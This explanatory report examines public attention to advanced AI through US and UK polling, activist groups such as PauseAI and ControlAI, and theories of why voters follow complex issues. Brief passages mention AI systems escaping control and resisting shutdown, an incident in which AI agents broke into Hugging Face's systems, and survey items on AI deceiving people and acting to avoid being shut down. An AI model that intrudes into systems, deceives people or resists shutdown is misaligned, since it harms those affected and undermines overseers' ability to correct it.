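# Public attention to advanced AI, and whom AI activists should try to reach

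## What it means to follow AI, and who is trying to change it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become an ordinary part of life in many countries. People use chatbots at work and school, and they argue about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run chatbots. Far fewer people follow the narrower debate about advanced AI, meaning systems that could match or exceed people at most work. They argue over whether humans could lose control of such systems, how many jobs would disappear and how fast companies should develop the technology. Activists who want to change how advanced AI is developed disagree about whom to address. Some want to win over the general public, while others would rather focus on experts and the people who write laws or run AI companies.

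### Awareness, understanding, concern and salience

Imagine a voter in Ohio called Dana. She tells a pollster that she has heard "a lot" about AI and, when asked, that she worries it might cause human extinction. She cannot say what a frontier model is (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build). In November she bases her vote on prices, because her grocery and electricity bills have gone up.

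Whether Dana follows AI depends on which of these facts one counts. When she answered "a lot", she reported *awareness*, which means having heard of a subject. Pollsters usually take people's word for it. *Understanding* means being able to answer factual questions about a subject or explain it, and Dana has none on frontier models. *Concern* means saying, when asked, that something is worrying. The pollster raised extinction himself, so her answer doesn't show whether she had thought about it in the previous month. Survey researchers call this a prompted question. An unprompted question would have let her name her own worries. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote, and AI has low salience for Dana.

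Dana is invented, but her combination of answers is easy to find in American polling from late 2026. In a national poll reported by the Associated Press (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Boston 25 News), 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities for the November midterm elections. In early exit polls published by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, and the economy came first when voters picked their most important issue from a list.

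These distinctions matter to a campaigner because an advertisement telling Dana that AI exists is wasted on her, and one telling her to worry may be wasted too. She might learn more about AI and still vote based on prices. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety advocacy*, from an organization that runs courses on AI safety, describes a strategy debate in the United Kingdom. Most participants wanted AI risk to become a high enough priority for voters that policymakers would act, even under pressure to use AI for economic growth. That goal concerns salience, so agreement in a poll is not enough to meet it.

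People can also pay close attention to one part of AI and none to the rest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, though not the most important one. People's reasons for opposing them were mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centers in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. The two attitudes are still connected, since people in the exit polls who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centers. But someone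 who votes against a data center because of her water supply may never have come across the argument about losing control of AI.

### Transformative AI and existential risk

Specialists have several names for advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means one far more capable than any person. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, set out a definition of this kind in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016). *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to its effects on the world. One of Open Philanthropy's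 examples of transformative AI was a system that could do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology, without their help. Such a system would qualify even if it were very bad at other work.

The term "transformative AI" confuses even people who use it professionally. *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* points out that some writers apply it to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that even with the industrial revolution as a comparison, it is far from obvious what would count. Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that most newcomers misunderstood its definition, perhaps because so many people already call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" and mean something milder. A pollster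 who asked Dana about transformative AI could not assume she had the same event in mind.

*Existential risk from AI* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example if people survive but can never again direct their own future. Much of the discussion concerns loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it or shut it down. Transformative AI could also turn out well, for example if AI did most jobs and everyone lived well.

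Some experts think these issues are urgent because AI systems are improving quickly and nobody has a reliable way to control systems much more capable than people. Others doubt that current methods will produce such systems soon, or expect ordinary testing and regulation to keep pace. Still others accept that the danger is possible but think current harms, such as those to workers, should come first.

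### The activists

Most groups that campaign on advanced AI date from 2023 or later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht two months later, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. By October 2026 PauseAI had become a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*. More than 300 people marched through London with PauseAI and other organizations in February 2026, by the group's own count (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

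The groups differ over how far a protest may go. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had taken part in PauseAI, wanted to break it, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 members launched in January 2026, interrupts industry events. It wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about AI. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence.

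Other groups concentrate on legislation. ControlAI, founded in 2023, holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes the group's most notable achievement as persuading members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk from AI. In the United States, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and labor unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to press for federal law through rallies. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the group's walkout that October across 50 cities and college campuses, which brought about two dozen people to OpenAI's San Francisco office.

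Researchers who speak in public are a looser category, because many belong to no campaign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded the organization Evitable to inform and organize the public. Campaigners rely on such people for authority. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a protester at a later PauseAI march in London who conceded to a reporter that his fears sounded like science fiction, then pointed to the number of experts who shared them.

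Some campaigners at these events fear existential catastrophe, while others object to immediate harms. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* observed this split at the February march, where the organizers had deliberately brought the two groups together. Outside OpenAI's office in October, one sign demanded water for people instead of data centers. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of how many people follow advanced AI issues in particular.

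### The inside game and the outside game

Activists divide their methods into two kinds. The *inside game* means seeking change from within institutions, through research, advice, lobbying or taking posts. The *outside game* means seeking it through public pressure, such as campaigns, protests and elections. A safety researcher at an AI company and an adviser who drafts a clause for a minister both play the inside game. Many groups do both. PauseAI's American branch arranged meetings with members of Congress around its April 2026 demonstration on Capitol Hill. ControlAI lobbies, but it also once hired a blimp to fly over an international summit on AI safety.

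Before 2023, almost all work on AI safety was done inside institutions rather than through public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how people who worried about advanced AI took research jobs at the leading laboratories or jobs in government and at think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main funder, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. In 2025 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, judged that most advocacy in this period had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

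This way of working was understandable. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most politicians and journalists regarded a machine that could threaten humanity as science fiction. The dangerous systems did not exist, so a public campaign would have had no product or accident to point to. Many of those who took the risk seriously were also technical people with no experience of campaigning. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that its protests are often small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

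A few people did address the public early. In a comment on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory says his nonprofit has been informing the public since 2021 and has placed about 40 pieces in the media, including four in TIME.

Working directly with policymakers has produced results, but some did not last. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to disclose information about their AI systems, and President Trump rescinded it. The European Union included testing and transparency duties in its AI Act of 2024 but has since postponed parts of the law. Britain set up a government institute to test frontier models, and other countries copied it. Some activists think these setbacks have strengthened the case for public pressure. Others are sceptical. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, for example, warns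 that a public campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

Knowing why few people follow advanced AI issues does not settle what activists should do about it. If most voters resemble Dana, activists might conclude that the public needs their help most. They might equally conclude that helping the public would take too long, and turn to expert communities (AI researchers, laboratory staff and policy specialists) or to decision-makers (the legislators, officials and heads of AI companies who can act directly).

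Events in 2026 have made the question about attention partly out of date. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Guardian reports that the number of people volunteering for PauseAI afterwards doubled to about 100 a week, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. These numbers are small compared with an electorate and count only people who were ready to act, so they don't show how far attention has spread or how long it will last.

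Researchers have four main kinds of evidence. Pollsters can estimate how many people resemble Dana and, if they repeat a question in the same words, whether that number is changing. They have more trouble identifying causes. In the survey on data centers, opponents leaned towards Democratic candidates even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but that alone doesn't show whether the issue changed anyone's vote.

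Experiments are better for identifying a cause. Experimenters randomly assign people to read either an article about AI risk or something else, then compare the two groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a reliable difference to the article. But participants read what they are given, often for a few minutes and for pay, whereas Dana would have to come across the article in an ordinary week and choose to open it.

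Political scientists who study policy-making compare what the public wanted on many issues with what governments then did, so they can find patterns across hundreds of decisions. But politicians also shape public opinion, so a match between opinion and policy does not prove that public opinion caused the policy.

Case histories of other movements show the steps between a campaign and a law, which large comparisons tend to miss. But it is easy to pick only the successes, because movements that failed are less famous. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that he draws hope from the successful campaign against slavery in Britain. A list of precedents that leaves out the failures will make success look more likely than it was.

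## Why most people do not follow a complex public issue

Many people tell pollsters they worry about a technical subject such as AI but cannot explain how it works. Americans also know fairly little about politics in general. In *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, Delli Carpini calls the average American poorly informed but not uninformed. In his earlier research with Scott Keeter, only 41% of Americans could answer at least half of the political questions.

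Most explanations for why people do not follow AI closely apply equally well to bank regulation or water rights. AI also has some difficulties of its own, mainly that its worst possible outcomes have no precedent and that voters cannot easily tell where the political parties stand on it.

### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it is usually sensible to remain ignorant of politics. Even a free newspaper takes time that people could spend on something else. Reading about politics benefits a voter only if it leads her to a better vote and that vote decides the election, because otherwise she lives under the same government.

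The argument comes down to a short sum:

*benefit of studying = chance that her vote decides the election × chance that studying corrects her vote × value of the better result*

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the chance of a tie in that state. The result was 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most, which included New Hampshire.

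The other numbers here are invented. Suppose one candidate's AI policy would cut Dana's own risk of dying by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to her, and 20 hours of reading would have a one in ten chance of moving her from the wrong candidate to the right one. Her expected benefit from the reading is $100,000 divided by 60 million and then by ten, or about a sixtieth of a cent. In New Hampshire, it would be a tenth of a cent. If Dana values her time at $20 an hour, the reading costs her $400. For the reading to pay in an average state, the better policy would have to be worth $240 billion to her personally.

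Few people would do this sum, but they may still sense that their reading won't change anything. Downs added that the benefits of a well-informed electorate are indivisible, meaning that everyone gets them whether or not they studied. A lower risk of extinction is an extreme example of such a benefit. Dana will be as safe as everyone else if other voters study AI and elect a government that makes it safer, but her 20 hours won't protect her if nobody else studies it.

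Downs thought a rational person might still become well informed because she enjoyed it, expected a very close election, or wanted to influence other voters or lobby the government. The people who follow advanced AI tend to fit this description, since many are enthusiasts, campaigners or policy specialists.

He also pointed out that everyone picks up some "free" information without looking for it, for example by talking to friends or listening to the radio on the way to work. People also learn from managing their own affairs. A home buyer learns about interest rates, and Dana learns about prices at the grocery store. Someone who uses a chatbot at work learns that it can write a letter and sometimes makes things up, but can use it for years without coming across the argument that people might lose control of a more capable system. Rational ignorance therefore predicts that people will know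 much more about AI products than about advanced AI issues.

The calculation changes if Dana cares about other people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan made this point in 2007 to explain why people bother to vote. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Suppose that 300 million other Americans would each gain the same $100,000 and that Dana cares a tenth as much about a stranger's gain as about her own. The better result is then worth about $3 trillion to her. Dividing by 60 million and by ten, as before, gives $5,000, far more than the $400 cost of reading.

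This result depends heavily on the stakes. If the average gain were $1,000 instead of $100,000, the benefit would fall to $50 and Dana would do better to spend her evenings on something else. A generous voter therefore has good reason to study AI only if she already suspects that AI policy matters enormously, but she may not suspect that until she has studied it. Studying AI also helps her choose between candidates only if they differ on it.

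The theory of rational ignorance explains why people stay uninformed better than it explains why some don't. Larcinese, in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters*, objects that many people vote and newspapers carry political information, although the theory predicts little of either. A defender of the theory can attribute this to personal taste, but that doesn't explain why one person is interested in AI and another in abortion or taxes.

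### Issue publics

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse gave a different explanation of public ignorance. He argued that the public consists of many small groups, which he called *issue publics*, each made up of the minority of citizens who care strongly about one issue and follow it closely. A farmer may know a great deal about crop subsidies and nothing about immigration law, while her neighbor knows the reverse. A survey on either subject would make one of them look ignorant.

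Converse reached this view by studying surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. One question asked whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. The answers closely matched a model in which some people had firm opinions and everyone else answered at random. Fewer than 20% of the electorate belonged to the issue public for that question, and the issue public was not a clear majority for any of the eight issues he examined.

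Some of Converse's critics blamed vague questions for the unstable answers. He replied that people who had raised a subject themselves during the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions about it. If he was right, some people who tell pollsters they fear AI have no settled opinion about it and would say something different next year.

Politicians and writers can argue fiercely about an issue without the public following it. In the early 1950s, American politicians fought bitterly over alleged communists in the government. During the televised hearings at the height of the dispute, 30% of Americans could not name any member of Congress who was investigating communism. Converse thought the nature of an issue was a better guide to how far it would spread than the amount of argument about it.

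Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, also concluded that most Americans belonged to very few issue publics, and that they joined the ones that touched their interests, the groups they identified with or their deepest values. People who considered an issue personally important thought about it often and rarely changed their minds. Converse's figures on race in the early 1960s show how strongly membership can depend on personal stakes. Outside the South, two thirds of Black Americans were intensely concerned about civil rights, compared with barely one in ten white people by the same measure.

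On this account, low average attention to AI is normal and does not show that campaigners have failed. AI probably has several issue publics. Illustrators whose work companies used to train image generators might form one, and people living beside a planned data center might form another. People who worry about losing control of AI would be a third, and there is no reason to expect the illustrators to join them just because both concerns involve AI. More recent measurements suggest that issue publics are even smaller and more specialized than scholars once assumed.

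Researchers disagree about whether members of an issue public vote based on their issue. In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, Krosnick (1988) acknowledged that earlier studies offered little support for the idea and reexamined it with methods he considered more appropriate. In 1990, he wrote that people do choose presidential candidates based on the issues most important to them. Leeper and Robison's *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020) concluded that the importance people attach to an issue plays an insignificant role in their votes. Part of its evidence came from seven American election studies between 1980 and 2008 (Good Authority, 2024).

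This dispute matters to campaigners who hope that an AI issue public will reward or punish politicians at elections. It casts less doubt on the claim that people specialize in what they follow, because there is separate evidence that voters look for information on the issues they find important.

### News coverage and the issue-attention cycle

Issue publics explain why different people follow different subjects, but attention can also rise and fall across the whole public. Downs argued in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, that many social problems pass through a five-stage *issue-attention cycle*. At first, the problem alarms some experts, but most people don't notice it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, they learn that a solution would be expensive or would require some of them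 to give up something they like. In the fourth, many become discouraged or bored, and their attention shifts to a newer problem. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, although any agencies and laws created during the alarm may continue to operate.

Downs thought this would happen to problems that directly hurt only a minority, came from arrangements benefiting many other people, and offered little continuing drama. AI currently fits the first two descriptions reasonably well, since most people have not lost a job to it and a great many find it useful. It is less clear whether AI will keep providing drama. A break-in by AI agents, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, can start the alarmed stage, and companies keep releasing new systems that could start it again.

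The Covid pandemic followed part of this pattern. According to Good Authority, the virus became the top concern of voters worldwide once it was spreading rapidly, and economic worries climbed back up the list after 2021 as the immediate crisis faded. But this example also shows a weakness in Downs's account. People may have lost interest in Covid because it had become less dangerous to them, not because they were bored or had learned what a solution would require. A fall in attention to AI would need the same scrutiny. The cycle is also too imprecise for forecasting, since Downs didn't say how long the stages last, and some problems, such as inflation, return to the top of the list whenever they get worse.

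News organizations influence how much weight people give to a problem, an effect researchers call *agenda-setting*. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the classic study in 1972. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and asked them to name the main issues. The voters' ranking of the issues almost exactly matched their ranking by the space and airtime they received in the news media the voters used.

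The match between news coverage and public concern does not show which came first, since editors also choose stories they think their readers care about. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested this in 1982 by showing people several days of television newscasts, some of them secretly edited to include extra stories about a particular problem, such as weaknesses in national defense. People who saw those stories came to rate the problem as more important. Agenda-setting theory therefore predicts that people will rate AI as more important when it repeatedly leads the news.

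So far, news coverage seems to have raised public interest in some advanced AI issues more than others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several widely reported warnings from experts. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Search data are weak evidence of how important people think a subject is, because a person can care about it without searching for it, but they do suggest that coverage of one danger doesn't automatically make people curious about others.

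Some people also miss coverage of an issue because they avoid the news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which surveyed people in dozens of countries, found that 40% sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017, most commonly because it put them in a bad mood. An article about human extinction seems likely to have the same effect, although the survey did not ask about that. Most of these people avoid only some news, and someone who switches off a bulletin about war may still hear about AI from a friend.

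### Distance, worry and the fear of death

Some people see the news about AI and still don't follow it up. Psychologists have proposed several reasons, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

One proposed explanation is *psychological distance*. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argued that people think more abstractly about events that are far away in time or place, that happen to others or that may never happen. People can picture their electricity bill more easily than an event that is years away and may never happen. An AI takeover is distant in most of these ways. It is also unlike anything people have experienced, so AI campaigners have no equivalent of the photographs of Hiroshima that campaigners against nuclear weapons could show.

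A 2023 review by Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues found that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them. It found mixed evidence that making climate change feel closer leads people to act. Distance may still matter more for AI, because a flood is easier to connect with climate change than any recent event is with human extinction. Even so, a vivid local example may not lead readers to follow the issue.

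Another proposal is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about one problem when they start to worry about another. Elke Weber used this idea to explain why concern about climate change might fall during a recession or a war. If she was right, worrying about grocery bills would make Dana worry less about AI.

The pandemic let researchers test this, and the results went against it. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that Covid had not reduced their concern about climate change. In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, distinguished worry from attention. When people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change, but those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. This fits the limit on time in Downs's calculation. Dana can fear both rising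 prices and AI, but she has only one evening to read about them.

The *fear of death* might affect public attention to AI more than attention to most technical issues, because arguments about AI can involve human extinction, while few arguments about an issue like bank regulation do. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death defend themselves by holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to AI and suggest that most people will dismiss a message about extinction for this reason.

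The experimental support for terror management theory has weakened. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about an unrelated subject. They then read one essay that praises their country and another that criticizes it. In early studies, people who had written about death favored the patriotic author more strongly. When 21 laboratories tried to repeat one of these experiments, in a study published in 2022, they found no effect on average. Supporters of the theory reply that some laboratories departed from the original plan. Even if the effect is real, disliking a critic of one's country is very different from ignoring a warning about AI.

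People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If something doubles every year, someone who sees it grow from one unit to two in the first year might expect it to reach 11 units after ten years, by adding one each year. It would actually reach 1,024. Trippenbach and colleagues trace this finding to experiments in the 1970s and cite later work showing that even highly educated people who know about the bias make the mistake. They argue that the public will therefore find it hard to believe how soon AI could transform society.

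This explanation applies to AI more than to most policy debates, although epidemics and compound interest raise the same problem. Its relevance depends on whether AI will keep improving exponentially, which experts dispute. Someone who expects progress to slow down may be miscalculating, or may reasonably doubt that the curve will continue. The bias is also in some tension with the finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, although people can find a pace alarming without being able to calculate where it leads.

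Finally, people may not follow an issue because they think they can do nothing about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He can picture them running day and night along his own highway, but he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

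Psychologists often treat this feeling of powerlessness as a barrier that better communication could remove. By Downs's calculation, the feeling can also be accurate, since one truck driver has almost no influence over national AI policy. People have more influence over local decisions. A resident who attends a hearing about a data center may be one of 30 people in the room, which may be part of why data centers have drawn so many people into politics. The evidence that feeling powerless causes people to lose interest is still thin, because people who have already lost interest may cite powerlessness as an excuse.

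### The knowledge gap

More and better news coverage could teach everyone something about AI and still widen differences in how much people know. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed the *knowledge-gap hypothesis*, which holds that people with more education and higher social status pick up new information from the media faster than others do.

"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" (1970) suggested several reasons why educated people learn more from news coverage. They usually read more easily and already know some of the background, so they can connect a new fact to something they know. They also have more acquaintances who discuss public affairs, and newspapers, which carried most of the detailed science coverage in 1970, wrote it for educated readers. The paper used the example of polls that had asked Americans since 1949 whether people would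 ever reach the moon. By 1965 belief had risen in every group, but much more among people who had been to college.

A software engineer and a cleaner might both see a report that a company has trained a more powerful model. The engineer may know what training involves and have a colleague who can tell her whether the claim is exaggerated. The cleaner may learn only that there is a new model. If this happens every week for a year, both will be better informed, but only the engineer will be able to follow the argument about regulation. The same could happen with any technical subject, such as vaccines or pensions.

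The knowledge gap between more and less educated people does not always widen, however. In American surveys covering more than a decade, heavy newspaper coverage increased the advantage of educated people, while television coverage helped people with more and less education about equally. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) found that education is mainly associated with knowledge of general facts about government, such as how its institutions work, while knowledge of current policy debates depended more on how closely people followed the media. Much of what there is to know about AI policy is recent, so a cleaner who watches the news may know more about it than a lawyer who doesn't.

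Simple facts can reach almost everyone. Converse's example was the 1960 American presidential election, when the news that John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, was Catholic quickly reached nearly the whole population. It took only a few words to express, and voters could see at once what it had to do with them. The claim that AI could kill everyone is about as short, but the reasons for believing or doubting it take much longer to explain. A campaign could therefore spread the claim to the whole public while only a small and mostly educated minority remained able to assess it.

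### Voting by cues

Many political scientists think a voter who knows little about AI can still vote well on it by borrowing the judgment of someone who knows more. A *cue* is a piece of information, such as an endorsement from a trusted group, that indicates which side to take without explaining the issue. Downs pointed out in 1957 that voters save time by comparing parties' general ideologies instead of studying every policy.

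Arthur Lupia tested the idea on an issue too complicated for most voters to follow. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance, sponsored by groups that included insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists. Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and published the results in 1994. Voters who knew little about the details but could say which proposals the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the details. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

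Lupia's result gives reason to hope that democracy can handle technical subjects. A voter who wanted cheaper insurance didn't need to read five proposals if she knew what the insurers wanted and had good reason to think their interests opposed hers. Dana could vote sensibly on AI in the same way if she found someone who understood it and wanted roughly what she did.

Voters who usually take their position on an issue from a party would have trouble doing so on AI at present. The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party handles it better, and roughly three in ten in each group say neither does. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, said she was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulating AI but didn't think the Democrats would do better. She may be right,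 but her distrust leaves her without a party whose position she can adopt, as most voters do on taxes or healthcare.

This could change quickly if the parties took opposing positions. Barber and Pope questioned the same people twice and found that a party's cue was less likely to change their position on an issue they already considered important. Few voters give AI that much weight, so many might adopt their party's view. The political scientist John Zaller became known for arguing that most of the opinions people give in surveys come from political elites in this way. He later concluded that he had underestimated opinions that elites cannot easily shape, and he gave issue publics a larger role in his account. On AI, a small, attentive group would then hold steady views while a much larger group followed their parties.

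Experts are harder to take cues from, because they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A voter who asks what experts think will get different answers from people with impressive qualifications. Experts often disagree about new technologies, and their disagreement often narrows as evidence accumulates. But decisive evidence that the pessimists were right about existential risk might come only after it was too late to act.

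The AI industry's position is also more confusing than the insurance industry's was in California. According to the Los Angeles Times, leaders of companies that develop frontier AI models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while Trump has resisted one because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A voter who distrusts the companies could reason that a warning against their own product must be sincere, or she could suspect that they want rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Californians could learn something useful from the insurers' support for a proposal because the motive was easy to guess. To learn from the AI companies' warning, Dana would have to know enough about the industry to work out why its leaders were giving it.

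## What surveys show about awareness and understanding of AI

Almost every American adult has heard of AI, and about half say they have heard a lot about it. They do less well when researchers test what they know.

### How many people have heard of AI

Since 2022 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, has asked adults how much they have heard or read about AI. The results below come from its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Some totals differ by a point from the sum of the two columns because of rounding.

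| Year | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 59% | 85% |
| 2023 | 33% | 56% | 90% |
| 2024 | 40% | 53% | 94% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 95% |
| 2026 (February) | 48% | 48% | 96% |

The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points a year through 2025 and then by only one in 2026. That slowdown may not be real, because Pew changed the question. Through 2025, a short preamble came before it. In 2026, Pew dropped the preamble and just asked people how much they had heard or read about "artificial intelligence (AI)" (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the preamble reminded people of things they had come across, dropping it would have lowered the 2026 figure and hidden some growth. Pew would have had to ask both versions at the same time to find out. The rise from 26% to 47% is unaffected because it happened under the old wording.

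The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a similar question twice in 2026, with more answer choices. In June and July, 23% answered "a great deal", 20% "a lot", 34% "a moderate amount", 19% "a little" and 5% "nothing at all" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The top two answers total 43%, compared with 45% in February and March. With about 1,300 people in each survey, the two-point difference could easily be chance.

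A third of Annenberg's respondents chose "a moderate amount", an answer that Pew doesn't offer. In Pew's survey, such people have to choose between "a lot" and "a little". The finding that half of Americans have heard a lot about AI therefore partly reflects Pew's use of only three answers.

People's ratings of their own knowledge have not risen recently either. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked American adults how much they felt they knew about AI. In April 2025, 47% said a great deal or a good amount, and in March 2026, 45% did. These self-ratings can't show whether people learned nothing in that year or learned enough to realize how much they didn't know.

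Awareness is similarly widespread in other rich countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews opinion research mostly from North America and Europe. It cites a 2022 survey of 17 countries by Gillespie and colleagues, in which 82% of people had heard, read or seen something about AI. The figure was 75% in the United States and 78% in the United Kingdom, but above 90% in South Korea, China, Finland, Singapore and India. By August 2023, 95% of British adults in a government survey had heard of AI.

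### What people think AI is

Someone who has heard a lot about AI may have heard only about chatbots. In February 2026 Pew asked people for the first time which technology came to mind when they thought of AI, and let them answer in their own words. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or the large language models that chatbots run on. No other kind of answer reached 5%.

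Awareness of chatbots has also grown faster than awareness of AI in general. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44%, while the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%. Pew's figures don't show whether the same people have heard a lot about both, but they fit the theory of rational ignorance, which predicts that people learn about AI mainly through products they come across anyway.

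A first association is a crude measure, since someone can think of ChatGPT first and still know the argument about losing control of AI. Longer answers give people more chance to bring it up. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers in March and April about how they felt about AI. The consultancy lists lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation as the most common worries. Only a few people said unprompted that even the builders of AI did not seem to feel in control of it. But the question was about feelings, so some people may have known about the issue and not thought it worth mentioning.

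### What people know when researchers test them

Most surveys meant to measure understanding of AI rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Dreksler and colleagues found that few tested knowledge objectively, and that many were written as if respondents were already familiar with AI.

In British surveys from May 2023, the share of people who could be counted as understanding AI ranged from about a fifth to almost three quarters, depending on the question and the level of understanding required. YouGov asked people how well they understood what AI was, and 51% said a great deal or a fair amount. The Office for National Statistics asked whether people could explain AI, and 72% said they could at least partly, including 19% who said they could explain it in detail.

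None of those people had to give the explanation. Cave and colleagues did ask for one, in a British survey of about a thousand people conducted in 2019 or earlier. They judged that 42% gave a plausible definition of AI, while a quarter thought the term simply meant robots. More people could probably define it now, after years of using chatbots. But in the government's 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, 56% of British adults already claimed they could give at least a partial explanation. Some of the gap between 42% and 56% may be real learning over three years, and some is probably people saying they know more than they do.

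Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, gave respondents a harder test. It asked them whether AI could already do each of 16 things and, if not, when it might. Most knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company. Fewer than half knew that AI could already deceive people, and fewer still knew that it could act to avoid being shut down.

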